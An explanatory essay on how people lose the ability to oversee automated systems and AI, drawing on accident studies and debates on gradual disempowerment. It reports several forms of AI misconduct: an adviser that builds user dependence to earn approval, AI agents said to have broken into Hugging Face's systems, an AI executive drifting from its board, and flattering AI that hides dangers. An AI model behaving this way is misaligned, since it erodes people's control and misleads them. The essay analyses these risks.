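Oversight is people's ability to see what a system does, judge it and change it in time. In a laboratory, a researcher can watch a team of AI agents and end the run if it goes wrong. In ordinary work, the people who should step in have other duties, limited budgets and little reason to expect trouble. They can gradually lose the ability to correct a system without anyone deciding to give it up.

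### Drift toward a boundary nobody can see

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, describes work as moving within three boundaries: bankruptcy, an unbearable workload, and accidents. Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and workers look for easier methods to keep their workload bearable. Both pressures push work toward the accident boundary. Managers can see their costs in the accounts, and workers can feel their tiredness, but usually nobody can see how close they are to an accident.

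Backups make this boundary even harder to see. Suppose workers at a plant make ten dangerous mistakes a year, and three departments check the work, each independently catching 90% of mistakes. A mistake then gets past all three about once a century. If one department stops checking, this happens about once a decade, so the department will probably notice nothing for years and may conclude that its check was unnecessary. If a second department reaches the same conclusion and stops too, the plant can expect about one accident a year. Neither department could have judged the danger from its own work, because it depended on whether the others were still checking.

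Rasmussen finds this pattern in the 1987 sinking of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. Truck companies had overloaded their vehicles, staff had let too many passengers on board, and the shipyard had added heavy equipment. These changes made the ship less stable. Managers had also moved it to a port where it had to dock differently, and had put its crew under time pressure. Each group was trying to save money or time in its own part of the business. Rasmussen argues that if the crew had closed the doors, another mistake would probably have caused an accident later.

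That last claim is hard to test, since nobody can rerun the ferry's history. The model also has no units of measurement, so an investigator can describe almost any organisation as having drifted once it has had an accident. Rasmussen's advice is more useful. He recommends making the boundary visible and letting people practise working near it, because wider safety margins often fail as people adapt and use them up, and safety campaigns work only while they last.

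### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The sociologist Diane Vaughan found a similar drift at NASA, where most people were following the rules. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she began studying the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger because it looked like a typical case of misconduct. But the records showed that NASA had a clear decision-making procedure and consistently followed it.

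The space shuttle's booster rockets were built in segments, with rubber O-rings sealing the joints between them to keep hot gas from escaping. On one flight, the gas damaged a ring. Engineers ran tests and thought they understood the problem, and the next launch went well. When the damage returned a few launches later, a second ring still held the gas in. Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy* describes how NASA then waived its requirements for the seals instead of stopping flights to redesign the joint.

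People can come to accept a departure from a system's design because nothing bad has followed from it. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. Her *System Effects* explains why warnings about damage to the space shuttle were easy to dismiss. A flight with damage was often followed by one with little or none, which suggested that the latest repair had worked. Some damage seemed too unusual to happen again, and damage that happened often began to look normal.

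By January 1986 the shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster. This was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed, because even if each flight had a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, there would be a 38% chance of 24 safe flights in a row.

NASA's safety reviews did not stop the drift. Before each launch, specialists at four levels were supposed to challenge one another's judgements, but those at the higher levels depended on the project's own engineers for information and mostly confirmed the engineers' conclusions. An outside safety panel was more independent but visited too rarely. Everyone knew about the damaged seals, but the way NASA divided the work hid how serious the problem was, which Vaughan calls "structural secrecy".

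The decision to launch was deliberate. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying below 53°F. Their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and the temperature at liftoff was 36°F. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people on board. But the earlier drift affected this decision. After so many safe flights with damaged seals, the engineers had to prove that launching was dangerous, and they did not have enough data.

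In 2003, NASA lost the shuttle Columbia in much the same way. Foam broke off the fuel tank and damaged a wing. NASA had accepted foam damage for years because every shuttle with such damage had come home. NASA had set up a new safety office after Challenger, but the safety staff at its centres still depended on the programmes they oversaw for funding. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board warned that other corrections would not make the shuttle safer unless NASA also changed how it managed the programme.

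### Rare emergencies and lost practice

Automation can weaken oversight even where managers take safety seriously. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) pointed out that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people. The operator of an automated plant has to watch the machinery and take over when it can't handle a situation.

Suppose operators used to handle 1,000 difficult situations a year. If a machine handles 99% of them, the operators get ten, and if it improves to 99.9%, they get one. That one is likely to be among the hardest, and they will have had almost no practice. Experienced operators bring a process to a new setting smoothly, while inexperienced ones overcorrect and make it swing back and forth. Bainbridge warned that a skilled operator who has only watched for years may become inexperienced again. The first people to supervise an automated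 plant have at least run it by hand, but their successors may never have done so.

Taking over also requires knowing what has been happening. Bainbridge notes that operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process before taking control. An operator who has to respond to an alarm at once does not have this time.

Even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Managers can make them write down readings, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they mean. An automatic alarm is more reliable, but then someone has to notice if the alarm stops working. If a computer decides faster than a person and takes more into account, nobody can check its decisions as it makes them. The computer may also hide a fault by compensating for it until it no longer can.

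Bainbridge recommended that operators run the process by hand for part of each shift or practise on a simulator, and that designers make machine failures obvious. Operators of the most successful automated systems may need the most training, because the job itself gives them so little practice. This advice is hard to follow for a manager under the cost pressure Rasmussen described, because it means paying staff to prepare for something that may not have happened in years.

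### What people leave to a chatbot

AI assistants bring automation into decisions that people used to make themselves. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of people giving up their own judgement in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. One Claude model first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A more capable Claude model then rated three risks from "none" to "severe": that the user would come to believe something false, leave moral judgements to the AI, or let it make personal choices that should reflect the user's own values.

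| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe risk of false beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that a user had adopted a false belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Moderate or severe risk, relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| Moderate or severe risk, health and wellness | About 5% |
| Moderate or severe risk, software development | Under 1% |

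At 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 would carry a severe risk of false beliefs. Severe risks to moral judgements and personal choices were rarer, but each still appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. Some users sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had written, then came back to say they regretted it.

Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe risk. Among rated conversations, such risks seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why, but the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed.

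The exact rates are uncertain. In a check against human ratings, over 95% of the AI's ratings were within one level of the human's. But the scale has only four levels, so an AI that always answered "mild" would be within one level on every conversation except the severe ones. The study also probably misses some of the harm, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so.

Sharma and colleagues also deliberately exclude the loss of skill that worried Bainbridge, unless it affects how people understand the world or act on their values. Their example is someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. By this standard, an engineer who can no longer find a fault without AI has not necessarily lost any power. But a company that relied on that engineer to correct its AI agents would have lost some oversight.

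Whether Claude was aligned in these conversations depends on the case. It presumably breaks Anthropic's rules when it encourages someone's delusion, but usually not when it writes a message someone asked for, even if that person later wishes they had written it themselves.

### An adviser whose user stops checking

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how reliance on an AI can grow. Someone who asks an assistant for driving directions may check them at first, then stop because the directions are usually right. A year later, the person follows every turn and could not find the route alone. Their goals have not changed, but they have lost the habit of overruling the assistant.

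Let r be the share of decisions in which the user does what the adviser says. After each message:

new r = (1 − δ)r + η(1 − r)

Here η measures how much the message builds reliance, and δ measures how quickly reliance fades. The adviser maximizes user approval, and users who rely on it more also approve of it more.

In Oberman's example, reliance starts at zero and does not fade. The adviser can give the most helpful answer, which builds no reliance, or a slightly less useful one that encourages dependence. The second kind costs the adviser 0.1 in approval now but raises reliance by 0.01, which earns it another 0.01 in every later round. Each round counts for 5% less than the one before. In a session of 15 rounds, an opening message that encourages dependence therefore earns:

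0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁴) ≈ 0.097

If the adviser gains even slightly less from a message that encourages dependence than it loses by sending it, it gives only helpful answers. In a session of 16 rounds, the message gains the adviser 0.102, which is more than it loses, so it does better by encouraging dependence. If the relationship never ends, the adviser does best by encouraging dependence for 64 rounds, until the user defers to it in about 47% of decisions. If each round counts for only 1% less than the one before, the adviser continues until the user defers to it in about 90% of decisions.

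Oberman invented these values, so they don't establish 15 rounds as a safe limit. The example shows that the same adviser can behave well in short sessions and badly in long ones. Developers would miss this if their pre-release tests only measured how much a single answer can influence a user, because the influence grows as the session continues.

Oberman finds that a fixed cap on an AI adviser's influence limits how much control the user can lose, while frequently wiping the adviser's memory can remove the incentive to encourage dependence. Neither measure reverses the effects of past decisions or restores lost skills, which the model leaves out. Memory wipes may also work less well in practice because they do not change the user's habits.

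The model omits the common case in which someone learns something from advice and then makes a different plan. In the numerical example, only messages that encourage dependence build reliance, but the driver came to rely on the assistant because it gave good directions. The ratings in Sharma and colleagues' study fit the assumption that dependent users approve more, but they don't show that dependence caused the approval.

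An adviser that makes its users dependent is misaligned if the company operating it wants to help them, but it is doing what the company intends if the company wants it to earn high ratings.

### AI agents on call

Companies that run large websites keep engineers on call to respond to alarms. Boris Tane, an engineer, argues that AI agents can now do most of this work, and he has started a company based on the idea. An agent would investigate every alarm, fix what it could, and call a person only for a new kind of problem, with the evidence ready.

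Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects some teams to hand on-call work to agents and thinks the agents will often succeed. Tane expects most teams not to hand it over. Neither gives figures, but if Tane is right, the practice was still far from standard in August 2026.

Hochstein worries that AI agents will try to fix problems they cannot solve. To be useful, agents need permission to act without asking, so they may make several changes before anyone looks. Engineers then have to understand the original fault, what the agents did to it, and what they are still doing. Hochstein imagines people having to fight agents that keep repeating a repair that does not work.

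This is a forecast, and Hochstein describes no case of it happening, but simpler automation has caused similar trouble. During Amazon's outage in 2025, engineers had to switch off automatic health checks that were removing working equipment. AI agents can handle more kinds of problem than such checks, but they are also harder to predict. Hochstein's example is the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face's systems. Few engineers would expect a colleague to break through security to finish a task. Those agents were misaligned, but an aligned agent could also make a fault worse if it misunderstood the cause.

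### The outages of November 2026

Two large failures in November 2026 show how long it can take to establish a cause, even when no AI agents are making changes. On 12 November, Microsoft's email and many of its other services stopped working for users in 74 countries, according to *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026). Microsoft (2026) traced the outage to a hidden defect in Windows that affected only the setup its email service uses.

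The defect had done no noticeable harm since July. On 12 November, Microsoft had less capacity than usual because of planned maintenance, had moved traffic from Teams onto the email servers, and was at its busiest time of day in North America. Microsoft says the servers could have coped with this without the defect. Instead, some stopped responding, and the service automatically redistributed the traffic. Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm*, adds that a system for containing such failures did not work. Neither the defect nor the heavy load would have caused the outage alone.

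The next day, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped flights from taking off anywhere in the country for nearly five hours. Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026) reports that about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds had flooded the agency's network and disrupted radar and radio at 17 of its 22 main control centres. The attempts came from two sites, in Texas and Arkansas, and the network stabilised when the contractor L3Harris blocked both. All of the roughly 3,500 aircraft in the air landed safely.

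People stopped the flood within hours, but they were still arguing about its cause more than two weeks later. Sources quoted by CBS News blamed a network update that had led to a crash (*FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights*, 2026). The transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, pointed to L3Harris's work on old equipment at a remote site (Berger and Rose, *FAA blames Friday's ground stop on 'equipment issue' during telecoms network upgrade*, 2026). On 30 November, L3Harris announced that two types of router were incompatible. The company also said that replacing a copper circuit with fibre had made the problem worse (Hanson, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, 2026). The head of the FAA then testified that the cause was a badly installed router combined with a flaw in a fibre line (Associated Press, *FAA leader says ground stop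 caused by bad installation of new router*, 2026).

These explanations could all be partly true, but they assign responsibility differently. A bad installation would be L3Harris's fault, while incompatible routers might be the manufacturer's. If old equipment was the cause, Congress should arguably pay to replace it, and Duffy nearly doubled his funding request after the outage. *FAA leader to face Congress* (Funk, 2026) reports that L3Harris had done similar upgrades at thousands of sites without disrupting air traffic control. Like the shuttle's 24 safe flights, this record gave people reason to expect the next upgrade to go well.

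On 16 November, customers had trouble using Chase bank, and United Airlines briefly delayed its flights. Many people suspected that all four failures had the same cause, and the homeland security secretary suggested that AI systems able to write and change code might be contributing. *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) found no evidence of AI-assisted hacking and reports that the outages seemed otherwise unrelated. The companies and the FAA did not name AI as a cause in any of their explanations.

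Several major outages can happen in the same week without a common cause. In one week, the outage-tracking site Downdetector received more problem reports from the United States than in any other week of the past year, but it counted only three major outages in 30 days, compared with the usual five. If major outages happen independently and average five a month, about one week in nine will have three or more by chance.

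Outages with different immediate causes can share a more distant cause. Walker notes that institutions are hurrying to update their software because AI can now find its weaknesses quickly, and that engineers who use AI produce more code for others to review. David Woods, an expert on complex systems at Ohio State University, told Walker that organisations are cutting tests and safeguards to work faster and more cheaply. This would fit Rasmussen's model well, but nobody has shown that it caused any of these outages.

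### When automation improves oversight

Bainbridge's point about attention also supports more automation. If people cannot watch a quiet display for more than half an hour, a machine should watch it instead. An AI agent can read every log all night without tiring, and it could give the engineer it wakes a better account of the problem than the alarm alone would.

Flying became much safer during the decades when automatic systems took over more of the pilot's work. But a falling accident rate does not show that people could still take over. Suppose operators face 1,000 difficult situations a year and mishandle 1% of them, so that ten end badly. A machine then takes over 990 and handles them all correctly. If the operators, now out of practice, mishandle 30% of the ten hard cases that remain, only three end badly. The system is much safer, even though its operators fail far more often when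 they are needed.

An Air France airliner crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft could still fly, but the crew stalled it, and all 228 people on board died. Accidents like this are rare enough that automation can still prevent many more deaths than it causes. Engines, weather forecasts and accident investigations also improved as automation spread, so automation accounts for only part of aviation's safety record.

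Giving a machine more authority can also be the right response to an accident. After the collision over Überlingen, German investigators recommended that pilots follow their collision avoidance system whatever a controller says. Bainbridge likewise held that people need a reliable automatic response to failures that unfold within seconds, and should not build a plant without one if they cannot accept the consequences of failure. But collision avoidance is a narrow task with a clear goal. An AI agent that looks after all of a company's software has a much broader task, and if another agent built on the same model checks its work, both may miss the same fault.

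Regulators also keep airline pilots in practice by requiring them to train and pass tests in simulators, so an airline cannot save money by skipping the training or the tests. Few comparable rules require software companies to keep their engineers in practice once AI agents respond to alarms.

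## Competition that rewards handing decisions to machines

A company that spends money on keeping its engineers in practice, or on any check that takes up people's time, has costs that a rival can avoid. If the rival's AI agents work well enough without these measures, the rival can charge less and grow faster, and the careful company must copy it or lose customers. Most arguments that people could permanently lose control of a society without any AI system rebelling rely on this competitive pressure.

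### The production web

The researcher Andrew Critch told the best-known version of the story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Technology companies compete to sell "management assistants", programs that study a company's finances and communications and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers soon find that the software can direct their staff without them. Companies that keep people in charge fall behind, so nearly every industry automates.

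The most automated companies negotiate and deliver fastest, so they increasingly trade with one another. Some supply materials, construction or electricity, and others use robots to build almost anything. Together they form a "production web" that can run without input from outside companies. One company in the web then develops software that can do engineering, including improving the management assistants. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced nearly all the human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

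These companies switch to digital currencies because banks run by people are too slow, and regulators lose the records they used to follow the money. Lawsuits fail because competition law is based on harm to consumers, and consumers are getting cheap goods. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving people or only keeping them content. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the web for basic needs and cannot shut it down. The web gradually uses up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need and machines don't, and humanity dies out.

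Critch then changes the details, but every version ends the same way. In one version, companies automate their engineers before their managers. In another, the banks automate too, and governments demand detailed reports. But countries with looser rules attract the companies and prosper, so stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind.

Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, one that involves many agents and tends to reach the same result regardless of which agent carries out each step. A harmless example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one stops at a shop window, the rest keep walking and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front. It can be easier to persuade the whole group to eat somewhere else than to persuade one person to leave the group.

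Competition similarly keeps the production web going. A company that keeps its human managers loses business to the others, and the web continues without it. Critch therefore wants both to reduce competitive pressure and to make AI systems unwilling to push people aside. In the discussion after the essay, Critch estimated at least a 10% chance that such a race would cause human extinction this century, and at most about a 3% chance of a takeover by a single AI system. The stories are not evidence for these numbers, because Critch wrote them all to end the same way.

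### Where would an aligned company go wrong?

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, objected that the AI systems in these stories are simply misaligned. A company with an aligned AI chief executive would also automate everything and trade with the fastest partners. But it would still have to decide how to use the proceeds, and its shareholders would value breathable air more than additional factories. If oxygen were running short, the chief executive would work as hard to secure it as it had to secure electricity. Competition explains why companies produce and invest so much, but not why none of them uses the results for people.

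Critch replied that the failure lies in bargaining between companies. At first, the AI chief executive meets the board regularly to check its decisions. The board finds that the meetings slow the company down and tells the chief executive to act without them. The chief executive warns that its decisions will then fit the board's wishes less well, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board would prefer that all companies kept the meetings, but a company that kept them alone would fall behind its competitors, and competition law may stop the companies from agreeing to keep them.

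Critch also treats alignment as a matter of degree. An AI system that handles 99.99% of decisions as the board would wish has only a 37% chance of handling 10,000 in a row that way. The meetings would have let the board catch some of the exceptions.

Christiano was not persuaded. In his view, a chief executive that keeps the board happy day to day while drifting away from what the board really wants is a standard example of misalignment.

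If an aligned system is one that does what its operator intended, each of them is right about part of the story. The AI chief executive that drops the meetings is aligned, because the board gave the instruction after hearing the risk. The one that uses up the oxygen is not, because no board intended that. The production web therefore shows how aligned AI systems could help companies give up oversight, but the catastrophe it describes would happen only if something else went wrong afterwards.

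Much depends on what it costs to keep people in charge. Suppose two companies start out the same size. One ignores oversight and grows by 20% a year, while the other pays for it:

| Cost of oversight to the careful company | Its share of the two companies' combined size after 20 years |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% |
| A single loss of 10% at the start | 47% |
| One percentage point of growth every year | 46% |
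| Ten percentage points of growth every year | 15% |

Christiano's side expects keeping AI aligned to be only a small competitive disadvantage, because an aligned system can compete as hard as any rival while people decide only how to use what it earns. Supporters of Critch's view expect a large disadvantage that lasts as long as the competition does. One of them, replying to a critic in 2025, predicted extreme trade-offs between safety and performance, so that companies might know how to align their AI and still not do it. That could well happen, but misaligned AI would then be the cause of the disaster.

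Two formal models explain how people might lose out, but in both, the AI does not do what its operator intends. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), companies' AI systems divert effort from useful work, which wastes the companies' money and lowers output, but also lowers wages. A supplier that runs the AI for many companies takes more account of what its clients save on wages, though this saving only moves money from workers to companies. *The Veto Variable* (2026) leaves out competition and argues that a single AI system told to promote people's welfare could rationally take away their power to override it.

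### Why institutions serve people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a broader argument that covers culture and government as well as companies. They observe that these institutions mostly give people what they want, though far from perfectly. People steer them deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But institutions also need people's work, and Kulveit and colleagues think this need does more than deliberate steering to keep institutions serving people. A government that depends on taxes and soldiers has reason to educate its citizens and keep them fairly content, and a police officer can refuse an order to shoot.

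If AI can do the work, institutions no longer need people's labour and so have less reason to serve them. People also become less able to steer institutions deliberately, since a strike puts no pressure on an employer that does not need workers. Where institutions already reward harmful behaviour, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people do. Because the economy, culture and the state affect one another, losing influence over one can lead to losing it over the others, until people can no longer command resources or change the outcome, even if no AI system ever seeks power.

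Being needed has not always protected people. Slave owners needed the people they enslaved and treated them terribly, so being needed seems to protect only people who can refuse to cooperate. Many countries also look after pensioners whose work they no longer need. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners vote and have children who work, and that even brutal regimes have collapsed when they failed to meet basic needs. As they point out, nobody has ever seen a society that did not depend on human work, so it is hard to judge how much that dependence matters.

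Oil-rich countries are the closest precedent. Kulveit and colleagues note that a state with oil revenue relies less on its citizens' taxes and can become more independent of its citizens. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) concludes that governments should tax AI before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. It also says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is untrue of the last two. Norway earns a great deal from oil and remains a democracy, though it was already one before it found oil. These cases suggest that a state that does not need its citizens' taxes may well ignore their opinions, but will not necessarily leave them poor.

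*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models the argument about need mathematically, for AI systems that have interests of their own. As long as these systems depend on people, competition among them helps people, because each has to offer people more for their cooperation. Once the systems no longer depend on people, that cooperation is worth nothing to them, however many systems there are. People then live on whatever the systems choose to give, and each system would prefer that another did the giving. An aligned AI system would not bargain for itself in this way, but a company or government using one might.

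### Wages and ownership

Machines have usually made workers more valuable. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, explain that adding hammers without adding workers to use them makes each hammer less valuable and each worker more valuable. Full automation would end this, because machines would no longer need workers. Trammell and Patel expect inequality to grow without limit, until the descendants of today's most patient AI investors own nearly everything. The economist Brian Albrecht is more cautious. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), he separates questions that such forecasts treat as one, including how easily machines can replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and who really pays a tax.

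Workers' pay has made up about 60% of the American economy for more than a century, according to 2024 figures that Kulveit and colleagues cite, so the change they fear had not shown up by then. But wages may fall with little warning. In a simplified model in their paper, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before it has taken over the last. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), a survey of possible remedies, describes it as highly plausible that workers will become poorer relative to the owners of capital and AI.

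Companies may automate even when this makes all of them worse off. Suppose ten companies each pay one worker 50, and each worker spends it all, divided equally among the ten companies' products. An AI system can do each job for 30. A company that automates saves 20 and loses only its tenth of that worker's spending, which is 5, so it gains 15 whatever the others do. But if all ten automate, each saves 20 and loses 50. A single company that owned the whole market would bear the full loss, so it would keep its workers. The example assumes that every lost sale is lost profit and that nobody else buys the products instead.

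*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) analyses this effect in a fuller model and finds that it arises only under competition and gets worse as AI improves. The model explains why companies might automate too much, but Yang, Mudireddy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* that it covers only one period.

Yang and colleagues instead follow a worker over time. In their example, an unskilled worker who does a training task without AI earns 10, rather than 15 with AI, but has a 30% chance of becoming highly skilled. A highly skilled worker can earn 100 on a new kind of problem that AI cannot solve. The worker does better in the long run by doing the training task by hand and leaving routine tasks to AI. The numbers are invented, but the example helps explain why competition makes the problem harder. An employer pays for the slow training now, and the worker can later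 take the skill to a rival. If every employer waits for someone else to train beginners, nobody will be able to take over when the experienced staff retire.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson (2025) accepts that wages may disappear but argues that people as a whole would not then lose economic power, because by default they will own the machines. AI can invest their money for them, so they can keep their share of the economy without understanding it. Even if AI systems earned wages, their numbers could grow until their pay barely covered the cost of their computers, and governments could tax whatever was left.

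In reply to Davidson, Kulveit pointed out that both ownership and taxation depend on the state. If the state stopped enforcing property rights, people who lived entirely on investments or benefits would have far more to lose than people today, who can still go to work if they lose their savings. One of Kulveit's co-authors added that in 2025 most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. This is a good reason to expect inequality, but it is weak evidence that AI will end up with the wealth, because the same laws also shut out most AI systems.

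The law could change to give AI more rights. *How to Count AIs* (2026) discusses a form of corporation for AI agents. It accepts that AI may come to control much of the economy, but argues that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) imagines that safeguard failing in a world where robots are legal persons and human voters are a minority. In both cases, people would first have to pass the laws that gave AI these rights.

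People could also grow richer and still lose influence. If their income rises by 3% a year while the whole economy grows by 10%, after 50 years they will be more than four times as rich but receive less than 4% of all income. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people cannot meet even their basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Relative disempowerment is more plausible, and it is easier to overlook because most people's lives would be improving.

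### Culture without human hosts

Ideas need people to spread them, so a belief that ruins the communities that hold it usually dies out with them. This limits how harmful a culture can become. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could remove this limit by creating and passing on ideas itself. They give a small example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot showed a moody, sometimes hostile personality called Sydney. People posted the conversations online, the posts entered the training data of later models, and other companies' models could then imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting.

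Davidson agrees that this limit has mattered, but expects people to keep control through what they choose to watch, read and pay for. If some people let AI-made entertainment ruin their lives, Davidson expects others to notice and copy those who are doing well. Kulveit objects that this argument treats people's tastes as fixed when culture largely creates them. Even a very rich person can pick up opinions from anonymous social media accounts whose owners have almost no money.

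Davidson answers that people will own the AI systems that produce the culture. But owners don't always use that power well. As another reply pointed out, many people already make clickbait for money, and a company that owns thousands of AI writers would have the same incentive. Because these writers would be aligned with the company, this is one of the better examples of how aligned AI could weaken people's control of culture.

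It is less clear that people would be persuaded to give up power altogether. One commenter compared AI writers to Voltaire, whom the French court read even though he undermined it, because few writers on its side were as witty. With AI, wit would no longer be scarce, so even if groups that wanted people to stay in charge paid for only 1% of AI-written material, theirs might be as entertaining as the rest.

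### Who controls the state's AI?

Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law means. Officials would keep their titles, but AI would do most of the governing. Davidson sees nothing wrong with this if the AI is aligned, because people are often selfish and incompetent, and refusing to hand decisions to something better could be a grave mistake. A government that gets the results it wants through AI has more control than one that makes every decision itself and gets bad results.

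Davidson also finds it hard to see how the few dozen people who lead the most powerful states and AI companies could lose power. If alignment works, they will have truthful AI advisers to warn them of a coming disaster, and a group that small should be able to make a deal to avoid it.

Kulveit replies that a government's AI will be aligned to the government as an institution, and that institutions serve people, including those who run them, less than they appear to. Britain's tax authority descends from offices that collected customs for medieval kings, who had a real say in these taxes and could spend the money. The authority still collects taxes in the king's name, but he has almost no say in them. Leaders might similarly end up approving whatever an AI aligned to the state proposed, while an AI that served a president personally would produce something closer to a dictatorship.

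The comparison with kings is weaker than it looks because, as one critic answered, English kings did not lose their power so quietly. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed, and later kings gave way partly because they knew this. Davidson also asks why leaders would not notice what was happening and change the AI's instructions.

It also matters who counts as the operator of an institution's AI. A tax office's AI might follow the written rules perfectly and refuse a minister who asked for a favour, which most citizens would welcome. The same AI could leave ministers with very little to do. But if parliament can still rewrite the rules, and the AI obeys the new ones, people still have control and are just not using it. They lose it only if they can no longer agree on new rules, or if something stops the new rules from taking effect.

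Truthful advice may not be enough either. Political leaders already choose bad advisers when good ones are available. A leader might also fully understand the danger and accept it in exchange for a hundred years of wealth and power before AI takes over. Leaders who refused such a bargain could lose to those who accepted it, and even leaders who wanted to cooperate might fail to agree on how to share the benefits.

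### Do the losses reinforce one another?

People might try to use their remaining influence in one area to regain influence in another. If wages collapse, for example, voters could demand that the state share out the income from AI. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this makes people depend on the state just when it has stopped depending on them. A government that pays everyone's income has great power over how they vote. Similarly, a state that protects people from harmful AI-made culture has to decide what they may see.

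Davidson asks why the connections would not work in people's favor, since people start with money, votes and cultural influence, and could use each to defend the others. One of Kulveit's co-authors conceded that economic and cultural power might keep each other healthy, but thought they could just as easily go wrong together. Mathematically, a strong connection implies only that changes spread, whether they are good or bad, so the argument needs a separate reason to expect the first change to be bad and too large for people to correct. Kulveit and colleagues give competition as that reason.

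In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička, a philosopher in Prague, disputes this step, objecting that such scenarios contain only feedback that makes things worse. They show a society sliding toward catastrophe without serious opposition, although people have often fought over new technologies and changed how they developed. Even when a technology makes something possible, people still decide whether to do it. Jedlička expects major social conflict as AI spreads, and thinks fear of advanced AI could disrupt society before the technology itself does.

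This complaint about the paper's emphasis is fair, but Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance. They argue that companies would spend their profits on lobbying, and that AI-run police and surveillance could stop a protest before it grew. Protest would therefore have to succeed before the police were automated. Conflict does not guarantee a good result, since a frightened country might automate its army faster.

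The hypothesis is also hard to test. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal framework that defines gradual disempowerment, even for military AI alone. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of the economy and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes. These measures would track how much people had delegated, but not whether they could still overrule the AI.

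### Most people or everyone?

Two different outcomes can look the same to an ordinary citizen. In one, most people lose their influence to a small group that owns the AI and runs the state. In the other, that group loses its influence too, and nobody can change the course of events. Sienicki and Sienicki propose a scale from 0 to 1 for how much influence people have over civilisation, but admit that it does not specify how that influence is divided. A society with one all-powerful ruler might therefore score well.

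Most of the arguments about wages, taxes and police support the first outcome, in which a few people keep power, much better than the second, in which everyone loses it. They explain why the powerful would no longer need everyone else, but not why the powerful would lose control of their own machines. Davidson therefore sees gradual disempowerment mainly as a useful way to think about two other dangers, misaligned AI and extreme concentration of power. Davidson estimates that each of these is about ten times more likely than everyone losing power despite alignment being solved.

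Davidson calls these notes very rough, and the estimate is a guess made after a couple of days' reading. Others, such as Zvi Mowshowitz, are far more pessimistic. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he treats the loss of power to AI as the default outcome, even if developers solve alignment, and doubts that humanity would survive it for long. Neither Davidson's estimate nor Mowshowitz's forecast is based on data.

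Davidson also tried to make the best case for the opposing view and found it more convincing than expected. In it, about twenty leading AI companies compete, and hundreds of others build products on their models. Customers prefer AI that flatters them and plays down distant dangers, so truthful products sell badly and make their competitors look bad. Companies stop offering such products, and eventually even their own staff believe the comfortable answers. The AI systems would be doing what their developers wanted, much like an adviser that makes its users dependent to earn good ratings. But leaders would not get the warning that Davidson's main argument relies on.

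Davidson still doubts that this would go so far. AI has to be truthful wherever people can check its answers, and that honesty may carry over to answers they can't check. A company could also keep a truthful model for its own use. And if AI were only slightly misaligned, millions of AI researchers could work on the problem while there was still time.

Concentrated power would not fully satisfy the strong form of the claim, because some people could still change course. For everyone else, the difference might not matter much. Past dictators needed soldiers willing to obey them, but a ruler with an automated army would not. Citizens could then be unable to regain control even if every AI system was aligned with its operator.

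The slow pace of these changes is the most hopeful part of the argument. Davidson points out that people will see the problem develop and can respond with better information and more capable AI than they have now, whereas a sudden takeover might leave no time. This assumes that people will recognise the problem while they still have the power to act. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* warns that the losses may be too subtle to detect before people have given up their authority.

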